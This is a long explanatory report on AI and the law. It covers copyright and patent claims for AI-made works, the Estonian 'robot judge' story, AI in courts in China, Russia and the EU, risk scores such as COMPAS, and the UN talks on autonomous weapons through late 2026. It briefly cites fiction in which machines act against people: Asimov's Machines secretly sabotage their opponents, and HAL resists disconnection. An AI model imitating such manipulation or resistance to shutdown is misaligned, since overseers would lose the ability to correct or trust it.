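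The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at what other parts of the act imply about authors. Authors can own property, since copyright belongs to them from the moment they create a work. Their copyright lasts for their lifetime plus seventy years. They may have a widow or widower, children, a nationality and a home. They sign documents when they transfer their rights, and they can form intentions, since a joint work requires an intention to merge contributions. The act treats machines as things that people own and repair.

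Millett added that no single item on this list is essential. An author may have no children, and American women wrote copyrighted books in the nineteenth century when marriage laws prevented them from owning the copyright. She argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only for human beings. She also cited a commission that Congress set up in 1974, which had called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. That description fits the software of 2025 poorly, but Millett used it only as evidence of what Congress had in mind when it passed the act in 1976.

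Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee. Under American law, an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff produce, which is how companies come to hold copyright in their employees' work. The court answered that this rule passes on a copyright that a human being has created, and that no such copyright existed here. The employee argument also fits badly with the one about fruit, which treats the machine as property, like a farmer's tree.

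The courts never ruled on the merits of Thaler's best argument, that he was the author because he had built the machine and given it instructions. He raised it in the district court, but the judge held that he had given it up by twice telling the Copyright Office that the picture lacked human authorship, and he hardly disputed this on appeal. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must do to be the author of a work made with AI, but it stressed that people can register such works.

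The court discussed science fiction when it considered incentives. Thaler feared that the rule would discourage creative work, and Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives. She allowed that future machines might, and noted that science fiction is full of creative machines far more capable than today's. Her example was Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but has an intelligence comparable to a human being's. She quoted Data's ode to his cat from the 1992 episode "Schism". She wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with such machines when they arrived.

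Legal writers who mention Data usually mean a different episode, "The Measure of a Man" (1989), in which a scientist wants to take Data apart to learn how to copy him. Data refuses and tries to resign, but a legal officer finds that he is the property of Starfleet, the service he works for. At a hearing, one of Data's friends has to argue Starfleet's side and switches him off to support the argument. Data's captain replies that copying him would create a race of slaves. The officer cannot tell whether Data has a soul, but rules that he is not property and may choose for himself. Teachers and scholars like the episode because it treats the question of whether a machine can be a person as a court case, with two advocates, evidence and a ruling.

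That was not the question in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the episode would have hurt Thaler's case, because his claim to the output depended on treating the machine as property, as Starfleet did. An episode of a later series, *Star Trek: Voyager*, is much closer to his case. In "Author, Author" (2001), a holographic doctor writes a novel and a publisher refuses to withdraw it, arguing that a hologram has no rights. The arbitrator declines to decide whether the doctor is a person but extends the legal definition of an artist to include him. That ruling would have suited Thaler better than anything in "Schism", but only as a precedent for recognizing the machine as an author, since the doctor keeps the rights himself.

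The court's reasons come from the statute, so they would all still stand if the ruling had left out Data's poem. The poem isn't a good example for the point about incentives either, as the people of Data's world have largely given up money. The passage also wrongly suggests that the law will have trouble only once machines think as well as people do. A much simpler program can already produce a picture to which nobody contributed enough to be its author.

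The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in force but does not endorse its reasoning.

### Chinese courts and the person at the keyboard

Chinese courts have ruled on AI-generated works without treating a machine as the author. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court refused copyright in a report that legal database software had generated automatically, because no human had written it. At the end of that year a court in Shenzhen upheld copyright in a stock market report generated by Dreamwriter, a program of the internet company Tencent. Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the templates and the conditions under which the program wrote, and the court found that the text reflected their choices.

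The best-known case came in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court held that the model could not be an author under Chinese law, and that its designers were not the authors because they had no part in making this picture. Li had written and arranged more than 150 prompts, adjusted the settings and revised the result until it satisfied him. The court found that this work involved enough of his own judgment to make him the author, and awarded him 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars.

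The approach does not always favour the user. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a claim over AI-generated pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, because the claimant could not document the creative process behind them.

American officials also consider human contribution when a person claims to be the author, but they demand more of it than the Beijing court did. The Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pages in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the images, which the artist had made with an AI generator. In 2023 it refused to register a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, who had entered at least 624 prompts, about four times as many as Li. The two differ because the Beijing court accepts that choosing and refining prompts can be a way of composing a picture, while the Copyright Office sees a prompt as closer to instructions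 to an artist, who then decides what the picture looks like. Under either view, a court can examine what a person contributed, but Thaler's applications gave the Copyright Office no human contribution to examine.

### How large is the gap?

Thaler found a gap in patent law. If no human has done enough to be the inventor, in most countries nobody can have the patent, however useful the invention. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing, in the English Court of Appeal, thought that Parliament did not have thinking machines in mind when it passed the Patents Act in 1977, and would have to amend the act if it wanted patents for their inventions. The Supreme Court did not address whether Parliament should do so, which is a question of policy.

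Thaler's cases could not show how big the gap is. The example of the engineer with the bumper design is more useful. Suppose she tells the system to find a bumper that injures fewer people. It returns two hundred designs, and she chooses one, builds it and tests it. In Germany she is probably the inventor, since without her the bumper would not exist and her choice mattered to its success. In the United States she may not be, because an inventor there must form a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, and merely stating the desired result doesn't count.

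The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, but it does not bind the courts. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) summarises a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that people accused of infringement will increasingly argue that a patent has no human inventor. If even one claim has no human inventor, the whole patent may be invalid. The firm advises inventors to keep prompts that show the AI was carrying out a human plan, such as an instruction to search particular patients' genetic data for genes that meet set conditions. An inventor who made only a vague request for possible cancer therapies would need evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

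A lawsuit over her patent would depend on those notes, and the idea of a machine inventor would not help decide it. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that buyers should treat uncertainty about who contributed what as a separate risk and price inventions accordingly.

Presenting the machine as an autonomous creator therefore hindered more than it helped. It drew public attention to the gap, and Thaler's losses produced clear rulings that a machine cannot be an inventor. But it required him to deny his own contribution, and he lost applications in Britain and at the European Patent Office that might have survived if he had named himself as the inventor. The denial also kept the most useful question out of the British and American courts for years, and judges in Germany and Switzerland reached it only when he named himself.

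A legislature could also fill the gap without recognizing a machine as an inventor. Britain's 1988 copyright act treated the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work with no human author. A similar patent law would probably have let Thaler patent his container and flashing light without any inquiry into whether DABUS was sentient. Courts would still have to decide who made the arrangements when the system's developer, the company renting it and the engineer using it were all involved. The Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2025) expects a similar difficulty to remain after Thaler's appeal in Canada, whoever wins, because nobody has settled whether a human contribution must be intellectual or whether supervising the machine is enough.

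## Machine judges: Estonia, China, Russia and the EU

Newspapers reported that Estonia was about to make a machine a judge. On 25 March 2019 Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* profiled Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, whose team was reportedly designing a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. The two sides would upload their documents, the program would issue a decision, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. This would have been a machine judge in the strict sense, because it would have decided disputes itself rather than helping a human judge decide them.

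Nearly three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition".

### How the story spread

Four days after Wired's article, Bournemouth University's *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019) said that Estonia's system might be the first algorithm with legal authority to decide cases. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* credited the idea to the ministry and named Wired as its source. Law360 Canada's *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* compared the plan with the courts in Ontario, where one family case had lasted 17 years. In the Dutch legal press, Arnoud Engelfriet described a fully automatic court and doubted that it would go well. MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour*,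 whose title plays on Asimov's *I, Robot*, discussed whether robots could take over Malta's small claims tribunal.

Press reports soon described Estonia's planned robot judge as already working. In June 2019, Archip (2019) told Romanian readers about a visit to the home of the world's first robot judge in *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!*, and reported in the headline that people contested only 10 percent of its cases. The robot judge had not started work, so the figure probably comes from a real Estonian procedure for collecting debts. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* reported that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019, and likened the idea to *Brave New World* and *1984*. The comparison is decorative, since the novels explain nothing about small claims.

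The story had some basis. Cowan's *Estonia* (July 2019) quoted Velsberg as saying that a "pre-analysis" existed and that officials had discussed starting with payment procedures and moving on to larger claims. Cowan also wrote that the justice ministry was leading a pilot that had yet to begin. The ministry's denial of "even an ambition" is too strong, because a senior official had described one to journalists. Its denial that it was building a robot judge is easier to believe, since the pilot due in 2019 never appeared.

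Legal and academic writing now contains three versions of the Estonian story. Ramadhan and Setiawati's Indonesian study, *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, presents Estonia as having adopted AI judges, though it also quotes the Estonian Courts Act, under which only courts may administer justice. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) turns the ministry's denial into the "rejection" of a proposed robot judge and praises Estonia for its ethical restraint. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) accepts the ministry's correction and finds no country where AI replaces human judges.

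### What Estonia was automating

The ministry did have plans for one procedure, the order for payment. A creditor files a claim online, the system generates the documents and sends them out, and the creditor gets an order if the debtor doesn't object. In 2022 court officials still ran the procedure and had to enter details such as debtors' addresses by hand, but the ministry thought it could become fully automatic. According to the European e-Justice Portal, a single department in the Haapsalu courthouse handles these claims, and the ministry said they made up about half of all civil cases. The ministry had two other projects that used machine learning, one to transcribe hearings and one to remove names from published judgments.

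Estonia's order for payment has more legal force than most of the tools that reporters call robot judges. Kai Härmand, a judge at Harju County Court whom the Romanian newspaper had interviewed, dates the semi-automatic procedure to 2006. She writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023) that an automatically generated payment order counts as a final decision that a bailiff can enforce.

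The procedure did cause harm, though not the kind that press coverage of robots had prepared people for. Suppose a lender gives a woman a loan without checking whether she can repay it. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge must ask whether the lender behaved responsibly, and may find that it did not. In the payment procedure nobody submits evidence, so if she doesn't answer the letter, she owes the money. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges eventually agreed to stop handling consumer credit this way. Härmand, by then head of the court's civil division, said "we're just creating more debtors". Estonia, with 1.3 million people, had over 80,000 consumer credit debtors. A more intelligent program would not have helped, because the form collected no information about whether the lender had behaved responsibly.

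Latvia wants to go further. In October 2025 Rieksta-Liepiņa, a lawyer at its justice ministry, emailed Estonian colleagues for advice on a plan for payment decisions that no judge "or any other person" would make, and asked whether Estonia's system had ever produced a wrong one (*Urgent*, 2025). If Latvia goes ahead, it will have something close to a machine judge for undisputed debts.

### D'Amato's computer and the films

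More than forty years before the Estonian story, Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, worked out in detail the idea of replacing judges with computers. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) considered whether people could live under the rule of law rather than the rule of persons. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that existing law could settle every case, and asked what society would lose if a computer applied it.

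His example was a road accident in another state, where a court must first choose which state's law to apply. The method runs as follows:

1. Researchers read every reported case and record the relevant facts, the name of the court and the result.
2. The computer uses regression, a statistical method, to find which clusters of facts go with which result.
3. A lawyer types in the facts of a new case, which a jury may later have to confirm.
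4. The computer prints a number, such as 0.476 or -0.77. A positive number favours the plaintiff and a negative one the defendant, and a number near zero means that the law is almost evenly divided.
5. A higher court reviews any case that scores between -0.05 and 0.05, and its ruling goes into the computer.

D'Amato wanted to start with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law, where he believed ordinary people would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to a perfect one. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, partly because an American jury can acquit a defendant against the law and a computer could not. He admitted that his system would freeze the law until a legislature or a higher court changed it. He expected that judges who reviewed the computer's decisions would eventually adopt guidelines on when to overrule it, which amounts to a formal rule of deference.

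D'Amato's article cites two films. He uses HAL from *2001* to argue that even a machine that defends itself against disconnection could not share the fear of a defendant on trial for his life. In a footnote, he recalls that *Star Wars* audiences were shocked when a robot calmly accepted that it would be scrapped. Neither film is essential to his argument, since he took the objection about empathy from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and his answer to it concerns costs. At the end he denies painting "a science fiction picture of a brave new world", which suggests that he expected critics to dismiss the proposal as science fiction.

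Better-known stories resemble the legal debate but did not shape it. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines manage the world economy, though human officials still believe they are in charge. When small errors appear, the robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs.

In the film *Mercy* (2026), a detective accused of murdering his wife has ninety minutes to persuade an AI judge to lower its estimate of his guilt, or the chair he is strapped to will kill him. The judge gives its estimate as a number, as in D'Amato's scheme, but there is no sign that the film-makers knew his article. The film came out after the Chinese and European rules on AI in courts, so it cannot have influenced them.

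In *Minority Report* (2002), based on a 1956 story by Philip K. Dick, police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Three psychics make the predictions, so the film has no machine judge. Before each arrest, a chief justice and a scientist confirm the prediction by video within seconds. The film thus has humans "in the loop" who change nothing. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, which looks like a ban on the film's kind of policing. The Act's recitals justify the ban by the presumption of innocence, a principle centuries older than Dick's story.

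### Rules in China, Russia and the EU

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which opened in 2017, is a state court with human judges. It hears disputes over matters such as online shopping and copyright, and the messaging app WeChat is one way of reaching it. Harvard International Review described it as a private court on WeChat and counted China as the second country with an AI judge. Net Group, a software firm, also wrote in Estonia's court yearbook that AI ran the court's hearings. The firm reported that China's internet courts had received about 120,000 lawsuits and ruled on almost 90,000 by the end of 2019.

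China's real systems assist judges and have a good deal of influence. One that Härmand describes, Xiaozhi, helps with disputes over private loans. It lists the factual questions to clear up, reconstructs the timeline of the loan, arranges the evidence into a chain and drafts the judgment. The judge operates it, but published accounts gave Härmand the impression that the judge has little room to change its list of questions. She could not find out what data its developers had used to train it.

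In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets AI assist judges but not decide for them, however far the technology develops. The software's output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The rule would exclude the AI judge in *Mercy*, but it does much less to limit Xiaozhi. Härmand found indications that AI in Chinese courts is also part of a reform meant to supervise judges more closely. A judge who is personally responsible for every ruling, and knows that software may flag an unusual one, has a strong reason to sign the software's draft.

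In 2017 a proposal reportedly circulated inside the Russian government to use AI against corruption in the courts. D'Amato had similarly argued that a computer has no class position and does not favour deferential litigants. A program cannot take a bribe, but the clerk who enters the facts or the contractor who maintains the software can, and neither would be visible in the courtroom. Russian practice since then has been modest. In 2021 magistrates in the Belgorod region began a pilot in which AI prepared orders for unpaid taxes, much like Estonia's payment orders, and the magistrates signed them. Senior judges have described AI as an aid and ruled out replacing judges with it.

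The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Similar uses in arbitration and mediation are also high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks and keep records, and the people overseeing the systems must be able to recognise "automation bias", the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. Purely administrative tools fall outside the category. A recital gives anonymising judgments as an example, which would cover one of Estonia's two machine learning projects.

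Recital 61 of the EU AI Act says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals impose no duties, and no article of the act expressly bars a machine from deciding a lawsuit. The stronger barriers are the right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal and national rules such as Estonia's Courts Act.

The act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A payment order system that checks a form and a deadline therefore probably doesn't count as AI under the act, although it may issue more binding decisions in a week than Xiaozhi does. EU data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, but lets national legislation authorise them if there are safeguards.

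Arbitration has gone further, because the parties can choose their judge by contract. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator must review it before it becomes binding. A start-up has offered Arbitrus, a service with no human arbitrator. Whether American courts would enforce its awards is uncertain, since Congress wrote the federal arbitration statute of 1925 on the assumption that arbitrators are people.

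### Language models against federal judges

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposed that society should accept a computer as a judge if a panel of people finds its written opinions at least as good as those of human judges, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). The test assesses only the opinions, regardless of whether the machine understands anything.

Later experiments examined decisions instead of prose. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes trial that two other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy swayed the judges, while precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law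 students had done in the same experiment, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

The human judges' written reasons in the original experiment did not mention the defendant's character. A panel applying Volokh's test would have read 31 respectable legal opinions and learned nothing about what had influenced the judges.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tests almost exactly the problem that D'Amato wanted a computer to decide. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident, where one state capped the damages. In some versions a firm rule governed the choice, and in others a flexible standard. The judges reached the legally correct answer only about half the time. GPT-4o made significantly fewer errors, and the newer GPT-5 made none. The researchers looked for signs that the case was in the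 models' training data and found no evidence that it was.

These results are strong evidence that current models apply the law more faithfully than sitting federal judges when the written record is clean, the facts are agreed and the question is one of law. They don't show whether the judges were wrong to depart from the law. A judge who lets an injured woman escape a damages cap may be careless, or may think the cap unjust. D'Amato would have called both arbitrary, but the American tradition of juries that refuse to convict suggests that departing from an unjust law can be legitimate. The experiments also didn't test disputes about what happened, which take up most small claims hearings.

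### Scores, drafts and signatures

A rule requiring a human to decide settles the question that *Mercy* raises, but it leaves open how much of the decision a machine has already made before the human considers the case.

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. All the scores rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned them and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis appealed because the company treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how the software had calculated his scores.

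In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. The court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every such report to include a written warning that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that no study had yet confirmed them for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggested they rate minority offenders too high. Judges cannot tell from this warning how much to discount a score.

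The dispute about race and COMPAS shows that a single score can hide a choice between measures of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of white ones. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both measures of fairness. The company chose between them before any judge saw the file.

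When someone asked Chief Justice John Roberts in 2017 whether smart machines might one day help decide cases, he answered, "It's a day that's here". The evidence on how far judges follow software is mixed, and judges with settled habits seem to ignore its output fairly easily. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that judges there released somewhat more defendants at first but drifted back to their old habits within a few years. In the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, software recommends a range of sentences for some crimes, and magistrates have departed from its recommendations.

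Judges may find drafts harder to resist, because rejecting one means writing another. Net Group's article describes an imaginary case in which a car owner sues a garage over a ruined engine and asks the court to freeze the garage's bank account. The program finds this request in pages of rambling text. If the judge agrees to it, the program fills in the order and, after the judge signs, informs the bank. The firm presents this as saving time on routine work, and the judge does decide. But signing a finished order takes a busy judge less effort than finding a reason to refuse it.

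Some judges have signed rulings drafted with AI without reading them closely enough. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, admitted that their staff had used AI tools to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the mistakes, and both judges withdrew the rulings. If the errors had been subtler, the rulings might have stood.

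European data protection law offers one answer to the problem of people who make decisions in name only. The SCHUFA case concerned a German credit agency that scores people for banks. Priit Pikamäe, an Estonian who advised the EU's Court of Justice on the case, argued for a broad reading of the word "decision". In December 2023 the court agreed that if a bank relies heavily on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the limits on such decisions apply to the agency. If the same reasoning were applied to courts, it would matter how often judges depart from a tool's advice, which a court administration could measure. The AI Act does not require anyone to publish that figure.

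Without such information, even another court may be unable to tell who decided. Härmand imagines an Estonian judge who has to enforce a foreign judgment, perhaps from China. The judge may refuse if the judgment clearly violates Estonian public policy, and would need to know whether AI took part and how much. Härmand thinks the judge should ask the other country's central judicial authority, because published sources seldom include this information.

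## Killer robots: a campaign, a film and the arms talks

Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately borrowed from science fiction. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots". *Losing Humanity* called on governments to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, before any army had them. Its reasons came mostly from the laws of war. It argued that a machine could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would kill too many bystanders for the military gain, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for what the machine did.

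In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Several of its leaders, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Jody Williams, had worked for the treaty against landmines, in a campaign that could show photographs of people who had lost legs. The new campaign had no victims to show, but the phrase "killer robots", which journalists were already using, gave newspaper readers something to picture. Charli Carpenter interviewed campaigners for a 2016 article in *Perspectives on Politics* and found them ambivalent about the association with films, which brought publicity but could damage their credibility with diplomats.

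### The trouble with the Terminator

Some supporters of a ban disliked the Terminator pictures that usually accompanied the phrase "killer robots". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC that he had asked journalists to stop using them, without success. He complained that they make autonomous weapons look like science fiction when people can already buy them. The pictures also suggest that the danger is a machine that becomes conscious and hates humans.

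Officials could use the Terminator to reassure people, because it is easy to promise not to build one. In 2019 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted ones that carry out some of the same functions under a commander's control. Russia told the UN experts in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the discussion's main problem. In effect, Russia was dismissing the concern as science fiction, though it did not use that term.

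Some governments have defined autonomous weapons in terms that fit a film robot better than any existing weapon. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent", a definition that a House of Lords committee criticised in 2018 as out of step with other countries. In a paper the same year, China limited the weapons at issue to those that no human can stop once they start and that can learn to exceed human expectations. A government with such a definition can support a ban, as China did that year, without giving up any weapon it owns. No drafter is on record as having had a film in mind, and armed forces have their own reasons to prefer narrow definitions.

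### Choosing among radar signals

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* was published, so officials must have been working on it before then. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is only semi-autonomous. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 revision kept this approach. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update within 90 days, but by late September the Pentagon had not published one, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relaying a Washington Post report.

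The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) used a similar definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair kept revising. The definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters or the user only means to damage equipment.

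Suppose an artillery officer wants to destroy the air defences in a valley. He uses a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead, similar to the decades-old Israeli Harpy.

1. Before launch, the crew loads a library of enemy radar signals and marks out a search area.
2. The munition circles over the valley and listens.
3. It detects three radars. Two match the library, and the third, at a civilian airfield, does not.
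4. It ignores the airfield, picks one of the other two and dives into it.

The crew did not know where the radars were or which one the munition would hit, so the munition is an autonomous weapon under both definitions. In a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair confirms that a weapon still meets the definition if people set a class of targets and the system chooses among them.

This munition has little in common with a humanoid soldier. It cannot form its own plans or turn on the officer. It does exactly what the crew asked, but it may still kill civilians if the enemy has moved the radar next to a hospital since the launch, or if the airfield uses a radar that resembles a military one. The draft addresses these risks with sensible measures that *The Terminator* would not suggest. It asks states to limit how long such a weapon operates, the area it covers, the types of target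 and the number of attacks, and to make sure that people can deactivate it in time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommends limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus that carried troops in the morning, because it may be full of commuters when the weapon strikes. The limit would allow the officer's munition but not a drone that hunts for people, and the Red Cross also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people.

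### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, made the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* with Russell and released it in November 2017, as the expert group held its first formal meeting in Geneva. In the film, a company chief shows an applauding audience a drone small enough to sit on his hand. It recognises a face, flies at the person's head and sets off a few grams of explosive. News reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. Russell appears at the end to explain that the weapon only combines technologies that already exist.

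The machines in the film obey their users perfectly, and the danger comes from the people who buy them. This makes the film a better guide for arms negotiators than any story about machines that rebel. It also shows a type of weapon that a treaty could describe.

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film was misleading because defenders would find cheap countermeasures, including netting, and terrorists were unlikely to get such drones in the numbers shown. Russell and three colleagues answered him in the same magazine a few weeks later. Evidence from the war in Ukraine has since supported both sides of the argument. Soldiers there hang nets over roads, and the two armies use small attack drones in very large numbers. Human pilots have chosen most of the targets, although software increasingly guides the last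 part of the flight.

The Institute now uses the film's title for real weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, says that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". He may have had several kinds of drone in mind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, is more cautious, citing activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in select instances but are not yet in widespread use. The Red Cross's view is closer to Tegmark's. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality, though its definition also covers munitions that hunt radars. Calling all of these weapons "Slaughterbots" makes it harder to tell which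 ones a government has used.

### What the phrase did to public opinion

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the campaign's language in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, describing the weapons to some as "killer robots" and to others in plainer terms. The phrase did not increase opposition, but participants who said they had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose the weapons.

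The result about wording is the stronger of the two, because the researchers controlled who read which version. They could not control who had grown up watching *The Terminator*, and people who already distrust machines may choose such films. The campaign's use of the phrase "killer robots" depended on attention from people such as editors and ministers. The experiment measured the opinions of people who had agreed to answer questions on the subject, so it could not show whether an editor is more likely to run an article about killer robots than one about lethal autonomous weapons systems, or whether a minister is more likely to read it.

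Other experiments suggest that facts about a weapon matter more than its name. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, found in a 2016 study that Americans' opposition weakened when they read that the weapons would work better than the alternatives and protect American troops. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three of the campaigners' concerns on a large American sample: accidents, unclear responsibility and the indignity of death by machine. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition.

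This is awkward for a campaign that wants a permanent ban. People who object mainly to errors may become less opposed as the weapons become more accurate, while the moral objection to a machine deciding to kill applies however accurate it is.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The campaign quickly got autonomous weapons onto the diplomatic agenda. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch in London, members of the CCW agreed to hold talks, which began informally in 2014. However, the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

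No country can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but the resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. Russia voted against and China abstained. A year later 166 countries supported a resolution that called for consultations in New York. The United States voted for both resolutions, but in 2025 it voted with Russia against the next one.

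In Geneva the expert group had a mandate from 2023 to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states did not have to agree whether it would be binding. By early September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to treat the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). To reach consensus, the group kept removing text. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to a report from the women's peace organisation WILPF. The Red Cross found that the July 2026 draft had dropped a rule in earlier versions that restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature.

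More deletions followed on the last day of the final session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and Xinhua relayed the Washington Post's account of a meeting closed to outside observers, with the UN cameras off. American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove a requirement that people review targets selected by AI before a strike. Clauses on ethics and on "predictable" and "reliable" operation were also deleted. The two countries each had about ten lawyers in the room, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted the final report's omissions but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

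The CCW's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start them. It was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran overnight and reached its decision early on Saturday. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his sequence of drafts is the most detailed account of the week.

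| When | What the conference would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as a rival to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Overnight | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
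| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The expert group now has until 2028 to write this instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a significant step forward.

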